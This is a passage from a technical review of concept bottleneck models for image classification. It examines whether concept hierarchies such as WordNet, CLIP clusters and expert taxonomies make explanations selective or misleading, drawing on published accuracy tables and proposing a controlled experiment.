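A linear classifier built to reproduce the CEM's predictions from its concept scores alone identified 69.7% of the birds, while the CEM itself identified 76.9%. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 52.2% and 67.5%. The same kind of classifier came within two percentage points of the CEM's accuracy when it received the internal vectors, so the information missing from the scores was probably in the vectors.

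### When the concept list is too short

Other information can improve a model's predictions more when the list of concepts is short. Researchers study this by deleting concepts from a dataset. For example, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes tests that reduce CUB from 112 concepts to 22, and AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, from 85 to 9.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compares how models using full and reduced concept lists respond to corrections. With all 112 CUB concepts, every model that allowed leakage became more accurate when a person corrected its concepts, although some gained very little. With the reduced list, several of these models no longer benefited from corrections, possibly because they relied on information that the corrections did not affect.

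*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes CREAM, a model that makes this separation explicit. According to the paper, CREAM's side channel mainly supports classes that the concepts cannot predict, and correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged. Training sometimes drops the whole channel so that the model learns to rely more on the concepts than on the channel. A user can also turn the channel off to get a prediction from the concepts alone.

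However, extra information does not reliably make up for a missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses a robot task in which the list of discovered concepts omits foot shape. Three of the models pass additional image information to the classifier, so they could in principle recover foot shape. None of them outperformed an ordinary network without concepts, even after perfect corrections to all their concepts. One of the three, a CEM, had encoded foot shape but made little use of it.

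A mask shortens the list of concepts for one photograph at a time, so it may create a similar pressure. The comparison is only suggestive, because a mask is meant to remove irrelevant concepts, while these experiments deliberately leave out relevant ones. But the young gull's streaks and the mistaken kingfisher's webbed feet are relevant concepts that are also missing, and they are missing in the photographs where an explanation would be most useful.

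Researchers also disagree about when a list is complete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* treats the 112 concepts of CUB as complete because they predict the species perfectly. That is true of the class-attribute table, where each species has a unique combination of concepts. Saralajew and colleagues call the same dataset incomplete because the labels of individual photographs are not enough to identify most of the birds. A hierarchy built from the table can therefore include every concept needed to identify a typical bird but lack some needed to describe the bird in a particular photograph.

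### A consistent explanation of the wrong class

When a high-level concept is wrong, the concepts below it are usually consistent with the mistake. For example, Wang and Paschke's model labelled a parking meter as a reel. Its choice of everyday objects over structures and vehicles was uncertain, but it gave "reel" 99.21% at the next step.

The probabilities of a node's children always add up to 1, even if none of them is right. So if parking meters belong to the other branch, as seems likely, the 99.21% means only that a reel was the best match among the everyday objects. The doubt still shows in the product of the probabilities along the whole path, about 69%, but not in the final step.

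A flat model, without a hierarchy, could list parts of a vehicle alongside parts of a fishing rod. Such a list explains the classification poorly, but its strangeness might help a person notice an error. A hierarchy rules out impossible combinations, so it also removes some of these warning signs.

Small error rates add up along a path. If a model is right 95% of the time at each of four levels, and the errors are independent, all four levels are right for

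0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of photographs. To get 95% of complete paths right, each level would need an accuracy of 98.7%.

If each level is right for 95% of all photographs, assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because a blurred picture is likely to cause errors at several levels. The share of correct paths could range from 80%, if errors never coincided, to 95%, if they always fell on the same photographs. Independence gives 81%, near the bottom of that range. In a tree, however, a wrong choice at one level leaves no correct choice below it. It therefore makes more sense to read the 95% as the accuracy of each step when all earlier steps were correct, which gives 81% without assuming independence.

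The position of the error also affects how many concepts are correct. On a path of three concepts, a mistake at the bottom leaves two correct, while a mistake at the top usually leaves none.

### Ways to recover from a wrong parent

Beam search lets HCEP keep an alternative path when its first choice is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of confusing "animal" with "object" near the root. The search still ends with a single path, so the user does not see how close the alternatives came. Showing the runner-up path when it starts from a different top category would reveal this uncertainty and require little extra computation, because the search has already computed that path.

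Keeping several parents active protects against a single wrong choice and restores evidence against the leading class, but it makes the explanation longer and less specific. With about 100 species active on CUB, the correct one is more likely to be among them. However, the mask favours attributes that many of these species share, and the explanation no longer shows which species the attributes belong to.

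A person can also correct the parent by hand, which in HIL-CBM's published example was enough to fix the fine class as well. The other results of Xie and colleagues set an upper limit on how often this can work, assuming that the figures come from the same models:

| | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fine class | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Wrong class in the right group | 9.0% | 12.2% |
| Wrong group | 15.7% | 12.2% |
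| Highest possible accuracy after correcting the group | 91.0% | 87.8% |

Correcting the group can help only when the predicted fine class is outside the correct group. On ImageNet, half of the errors are confusions within the correct group, such as mistaking one dog breed for another, so they would remain. The upper limit also optimistically assumes that the correct class always ranks first once the other groups are removed.

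*Measuring What Matters* reports that most models became more accurate when a person corrected concepts from carefully chosen lists, but that corrections could lower accuracy when an automated method produced the list. Many hierarchical models get their concepts from language models, so they may carry the same risk. In CF-CBM, changing an active class name would change the permitted attributes but leave the patches' switches unchanged.

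A user has to suspect that a parent is wrong before correcting it. When HIL-CBM's two levels disagree, the user has a reason to check. A single path cannot contain such a disagreement, so its user has to rely on the probabilities, the size of the remainder or their own judgement of the image.

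## Does the choice of hierarchy bias the explanation?

A hierarchy can bias an explanation by making it selective or misleading. An explanation is selective if the hierarchy determines in advance which concepts can appear in it. It is misleading if the hierarchy causes it to include concepts that did not affect the model's answer or omit ones that did. When a model's explanation must be a path through a concept tree, it is selective by design, because only the paths in that tree are available. Determining whether it is also misleading requires evidence about how the trained model reaches its answers.

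An invented example with four classes shows why the two senses need separating. One tree sorts the classes by kind, the other by setting, and both have to classify a photograph of a gull:

| | Tree by kind | Tree by setting |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | animals (gull, sparrow) or vehicles (boat, truck) | water (gull, boat) or land (sparrow, truck) |
| Concept that decides it | feathers | waves |
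| Second choice | gull or sparrow | gull or boat |
| Concept that decides it | webbed feet | beak |

Both models can classify every ordinary photograph correctly, yet their explanations for the gull have no concept in common. Neither explanation is necessarily misleading, because changing the tree means training a new model, and the model whose tree is organized by setting does use the waves. If the gull stood on a lawn, that model would probably take the land branch and predict "sparrow". Its explanation would be misleading if it included "beak" for a gull at sea but the prediction stayed the same whatever the beak score was.

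### Three trees for the same classes

Wang and Paschke came closest to testing this when they built Concept Flow Models on three kinds of tree. The first was their usual CLIP-based tree. They built the second from the weights of a linear classifier trained on CLIP vectors, using the method of Wan and colleagues. For the third, a random tree, they gave every class a random vector before clustering, so a cat could share a branch with a truck. They chose the concepts for each tree after building it.

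| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | UCF-101 | CUB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 90.82% | 69.97% | 81.53% | 60.44% | 60.35% |
| Weight-based tree | 91.00% | 71.13% | 82.28% | 66.24% | 70.84% |
| CLIP-based tree | 92.26% | 72.16% | 85.44% | 65.79% | 71.24% |

The random tree comes last on every dataset, which Wang and Paschke take as a sign that a tree needs semantically coherent groups. The results on TinyImageNet and CUB support this, since the random tree trails the CLIP-based tree there by eleven and five points. On CIFAR-10 the gap is only 1.4 points, and the random tree's 90.82% is close to the 90.93% that the flat model LaBo reached in the main experiments, so one could hardly tell from accuracy that the groups are nonsense. The choice of phrases mattered far more on CIFAR-10, where picking them arbitrarily lowered the CLIP-based tree's accuracy by eleven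 points.

Part of the random tree's deficit may come from its shape. Clustering random vectors can produce a tree that is either more balanced or less balanced than one built from real vectors, and nodes with more branches receive more concepts. A cleaner control would keep the shape of the CLIP-based tree and shuffle the class names at its leaves.

The comparison doesn't include the spread between runs. In the main experiments, the standard deviation of accuracy over three runs was up to about half a point, and the CLIP-based tree's accuracy differed from the figures in this table by up to 0.8 points. The weight-based and CLIP-based trees are 0.45 points apart on CUB and 0.40 on TinyImageNet, which is too close to rank them. One is clearly more accurate than the other only on UCF-101, where the gap is three points.

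Hierarchies with nearly equal accuracy may still send the same photograph through different concepts, so accuracy is not enough to choose between them. Someone who chose the weight-based tree for CUB because it was 0.45 points more accurate would also be choosing its explanations, for a reason unrelated to explanation. Wang and Paschke compared the accuracy of the three trees but not their explanations, so it is unknown how much the explanations differ.

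A different hierarchy would probably change the explanation. The method looks for phrases that distinguish the classes below a node, so moving a class to another branch changes which classes its phrases must distinguish it from. In the published example paths, the hierarchy also influenced the candidate phrases, because the prompt for them named each class's parents and siblings.

### Older experiments

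The question is older than concept-based trees. In 2020, Wan and colleagues compared hierarchies for their Neural-Backed Decision Trees, which have named nodes but no concepts:

| Accuracy with a ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree from the network's own weights | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| WordNet | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| Conventional decision tree, built by information gain | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |

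The pattern resembles the one in the later experiment. All three trees are within a point of each other in accuracy with ten classes, but the gaps grow with 100 or 200. Ten classes are apparently easy to separate under almost any grouping, so accuracy on datasets with so few classes is a poor way to judge a hierarchy.

Wan and colleagues also found that two networks trained on the same ten classes can produce different trees. A WideResNet with 97.6% accuracy separated the animals from the vehicles. A smaller ResNet with 93.6% accuracy grouped the airplane with the cat and the frog, so its users would have seen explanations that treated airplanes as related to frogs. The researchers believe that more accurate networks arrange classes in a more visually sensible way, but two networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

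A hierarchy can also shape training without being part of the model. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, wanted classifiers to make milder errors, such as mistaking a lamppost for a tree instead of a person for a tree. One of their methods spreads the training label over related classes. The share of class A is proportional to

exp(−β · d(A, correct class))

where d is the height of the lowest group containing both classes, divided by the height of the tree. With β = 5, a close relative at d = 0.25 gets 0.29 times the share of the correct class, and a class from the far side of the tree gets 0.007 times. On iNaturalist'19, a set of photographs of 1,010 species, the method with β = 10 reduced the average height of a mistake from 2.43 to 2.10 levels. It also raised the error rate from 44% to 56%.

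Bertinetto and colleagues then randomised the hierarchy and trained again. The new models' mistakes were much farther from the correct class in the random hierarchy than the original models' mistakes were in the real one. The networks evidently could not learn to confuse species that were related only by their place in the random tree. Yet in several settings the random hierarchy led to fewer errors in total. The researchers speculate that a realistic hierarchy keeps a network from exploiting convenient but brittle correlations. If so, choosing the hierarchy with the highest accuracy could mean choosing the one that does the least to prevent the network from using such correlations.

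These experiments all trained new models for each hierarchy. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, left the model alone and changed only the material for explaining it. The model was a ResNet18 that recognises 365 types of scene. They ran it on two collections of images with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted a sparse linear formula that predicts the model's answers from the labels. The concepts with the largest weights formed the explanation:

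| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

They published such pairs for ten randomly selected scenes. No pair shares more than one concept, unless "shelf" and "shelves" count as the same, and the average Jaccard index is about 0.1. The complete formulas may overlap more, since the published lists contain only the largest weights.

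Two other explanation methods were just as sensitive to the choice of image collection. One assigns a concept to individual neurons, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The other finds a direction in the network's internal space for each concept. For 32 concepts that appear in both collections, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that these differences come from the contents of the collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images.

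Because the classifier never changed, its inner workings cannot account for the differences between the explanations. Explanations of this kind can therefore be misleading as well as selective. The result applies only partly to concept bottleneck models (CBMs), because Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their explanations afterwards, whereas a CBM computes its prediction from its concept scores. The researchers also varied the images and the available concepts rather than a hierarchy.

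They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. One explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each of these was harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably doesn't rely on toilets to recognise bathrooms. On CUB, too, the attributes were harder to learn than the species. This fits the suspicion that a model may identify the bird first and infer its attributes from the species, though the comparison favours the classes because the concept predictors were only linear layers on a network trained for a different task.

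### What each source of hierarchies favours

WordNet groups nouns by meaning, which need not match how things look in photographs. Wan and colleagues point out that it places "bird" closer to "cat" than to "plane", although birds and planes both tend to appear against the sky. It also has no categories for shared attributes or settings, such as the cylindrical shape of pencils and wires or the water where fish and boats are found. A model may well use the shape or the water to classify an image, but a path through WordNet can't express that.

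In HCEP, each step on the path is the difference between a category's vector and its parent's, so what a step represents depends on the parent. In an invented space with two dimensions, "animal-like" and "sky", let a bird be (1, 1), a cat (1, 0) and a plane (0, 1). If the bird shares a parent with the cat, the parent is their average, (1, 0.5), and the step to "bird" is (0, 0.5), which is all "sky". If it shares a parent with the plane, the parent is (0.5, 1), and the step is (0.5, 0), which is all "animal-like". Both paths add up to (1, 1) and fit the photograph perfectly, although the step labelled "bird" represents something different in each.

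Two papers that both use WordNet can still give the same image different explanations, because a WordNet category can have several parents and papers handle this differently. Bertinetto and colleagues cut the network down to a single tree. They kept the longest path from each class to the top, broke ties by choosing the path that added the fewest categories, and removed categories with only one child. The top category was then "entity", which includes abstract ideas, instead of "physical entity", because bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights come under abstract concepts in WordNet. They moved these classes by hand. Nguyen and colleagues instead accept any valid path.

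**Expert taxonomies and tables** reflect the purposes of the experts. The iNaturalist taxonomy groups species by descent. Swifts and swallows look alike in flight, but such a taxonomy would separate them near the top because they belong to different orders of birds. The attribute table for CUB is limited almost entirely to body parts, so if a model uses the water behind a gull, no attribute in the table can represent it.

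Language models usually group classes by their names, without looking at the images, so the groups reflect how people write about things. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these taxonomies can contain inconsistencies and unclear relationships. Different researchers can also group the same classes differently. For CIFAR-100, HIL-CBM uses the dataset's own 20 superclasses, while HCEP uses a tree from a language model. The two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the hierarchy.

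**Clusters of image vectors** reflect the images' appearance, including the background, and depend on the network that produced the vectors. Wang and Paschke acknowledge that the tree changes with the version of CLIP and the pruning threshold, and they suggest manual review for specialised subjects. Their example paths come from a larger version of CLIP than their main accuracy results, so the two may be based on different trees.

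Clusters also need names, which can suggest the wrong reason for the grouping. When Wan and colleagues tested the label "animal or vehicle" on unfamiliar classes, it was roughly right, with between 80% and 95% of the photographs going to the expected side. But 90% of teddy bears also went to the animal side, most often to "dog". The branch responds to things that look like animals, which the word "animal" doesn't convey. The seashore photographs that went to the vehicle side are a more serious problem, because the label doesn't reveal that the branch relied on water.

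**Learned groups**, like those in *CHOQOLATE*, seem to avoid the problem, because nobody specifies them. But the researchers still chose the list of concepts and the number of groups, and the groups depend on the class labels and the CLIP scores. The paper's analysis of a single layer adds another influence. During training, each weight changes in proportion to

(classification error) × (current weight) × (input − output of the node)

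where the input is a concept score or the minimum or maximum of two scores. A weight that becomes small early on therefore hardly changes afterwards. Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel use this to explain why each node ends up with few concepts. It also suggests that the starting values could influence which concepts those are, so two training runs might organise the same concepts differently.

### Is a flat list more neutral?

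One argument for hierarchies is that they are explicit, so people can find and correct their biases more easily than biases hidden in a model's weights. Anyone can read the tree before the model classifies any photographs, object to a branch and replace it. Bertinetto and colleagues found the misfiled traffic lights by looking at the tree.

A flat list isn't neutral either, because someone chose the prompt, the language model that wrote the phrases, and the filters that deleted some of them. Wang and Paschke's main experiments include two flat models that get their phrases from different sources. PCBM uses a database of everyday knowledge, and LaBo uses GPT-3.

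| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM | 91.15% | 68.98% | 71.07% | 73.08% |
| LaBo | 90.93% | 70.98% | 69.86% | 72.86% |

The two never differ in accuracy by more than two points, and each is ahead on some datasets. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing the right list, as it is to choosing the right hierarchy. The contradictory explanations of the hockey arena didn't involve a hierarchy.

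Publishing the concept tree is a good defence against the charge that an explanation is selective, because every explanation draws on some vocabulary and readers can see the limits of this one. It doesn't answer the charge that an explanation is misleading, because the tree shows which paths are possible but not whether the concepts on the chosen path affected the prediction.

People may also be unable to inspect so many concepts. The table for CUB has 200 × 312 = 62,400 entries, and WordNet contributes more than 1,000 categories for ImageNet. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested much shorter explanations with 125 participants. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when given eight concepts, but only 57% when given 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. Even eight-concept explanations hardly helped them predict the model's answer. They were right 65% of the time, compared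 with 60% for people who saw example images instead, and individual results varied widely. A tree is easier to inspect because it can present a few concepts at a time. A reader can check one path in a minute, but the tree's designers should be the ones to check all of it.

### A test that varies only the hierarchy

A decisive test would change only the hierarchy and keep the photographs, concepts and image network fixed. CUB would be a suitable dataset. The test could compare a CLIP-based tree, a weight-based tree, the dataset's biological taxonomy and a language model's grouping. The control would be the CLIP-based tree with its species shuffled. All trees would draw on the same pool of phrases, which wouldn't mention parents or siblings, and have the same total number of concepts.

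The next step is to measure how much the explanations differ. For each photograph, one would compute the Jaccard index between the sets of, say, nine concepts that contributed most in models with different trees. This number means little on its own, because two models with the same tree can also disagree. In Wang and Paschke's CUB experiments, the number of effective concepts varied between runs by 13 around an average of 109, while accuracy varied by only half a point. Each tree therefore needs several training runs with different random seeds. Five seeds for each of two trees would give 20 pairs of models with the same tree and 25 with different trees.

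If the average overlap is 0.60 for the same tree and 0.25 for different trees, the hierarchy has a large influence on the explanation. If the two values are 0.30 and 0.28, the explanations are unstable, but the hierarchy is not the main cause. The baseline is the overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.08 for two random selections of nine concepts from a pool of 60.

The comparison should include only photographs for which both models predict the same class, since different predictions would come with different reasons. Near-synonyms such as "furry" and "fluffy" should count as a match. The index could also distort the result because it ignores order. One tree might use "wings" first and "eyes" second to recognise a bird, and another might reverse them. Their lists would match perfectly, although "wings" separates the bird from a cat in one tree and from both cats and dogs in the other.

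A low overlap would show only that the hierarchy affects which concepts are selected. To test whether the explanations are misleading, one would remove the named concepts from each trained model and see whether its prediction changes. *CHOQOLATE* removes a concept by setting every weight that involves it to zero, including those for pairs, and rescaling the rest so that they again add up to 1. In a Concept Flow Model, it would be better to replace the concept's score with its average over the training images, because CLIP scores are rarely close to zero and a zero would itself be a strong signal.

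Removal needs a control too, because deleting anything may disturb a model. One would delete equally many concepts that the model used but the explanation didn't name. If deleting the named concepts changes 60% of predictions and deleting the others changes 10%, the explanation has picked out what mattered. If both change 15%, it has not. Together, the two measurements separate four outcomes:

| | Removing the named concepts changes many predictions | Removing them changes no more than removing others |
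|---|---|---|
| **Different trees name different concepts** | the hierarchy shapes what the model relies on, and the explanation reports it | the hierarchy shapes the explanation, which is misleading |
| **Different trees name similar concepts** | the hierarchy has little influence, and the explanation can be trusted further | the explanation is stable but misleading, and the hierarchy is probably not the cause |

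The right-hand column needs careful interpretation, because a model may rely on "furry" and still give the same answer without it if "fluffy" supplies the same information. Removing whole groups of similar phrases would reduce this problem. In CF-CBM, one would also have to neutralise the mask, which could otherwise still pass on a prediction of the class after the attributes were removed.

Researchers have carried out parts of this test. Wang and Paschke varied the tree and measured accuracy, and *CHOQOLATE* removed named concepts from a model with a single learned structure. Combining the two, with five trees and five seeds each, would take at most about five days on one graphics card, since building and training one Concept Flow Model takes between six minutes and five hours, depending on the dataset. Including photographs such as the gull on the lawn would make the test more informative,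 because models that give the same answers on ordinary pictures for different reasons should give different answers on these.
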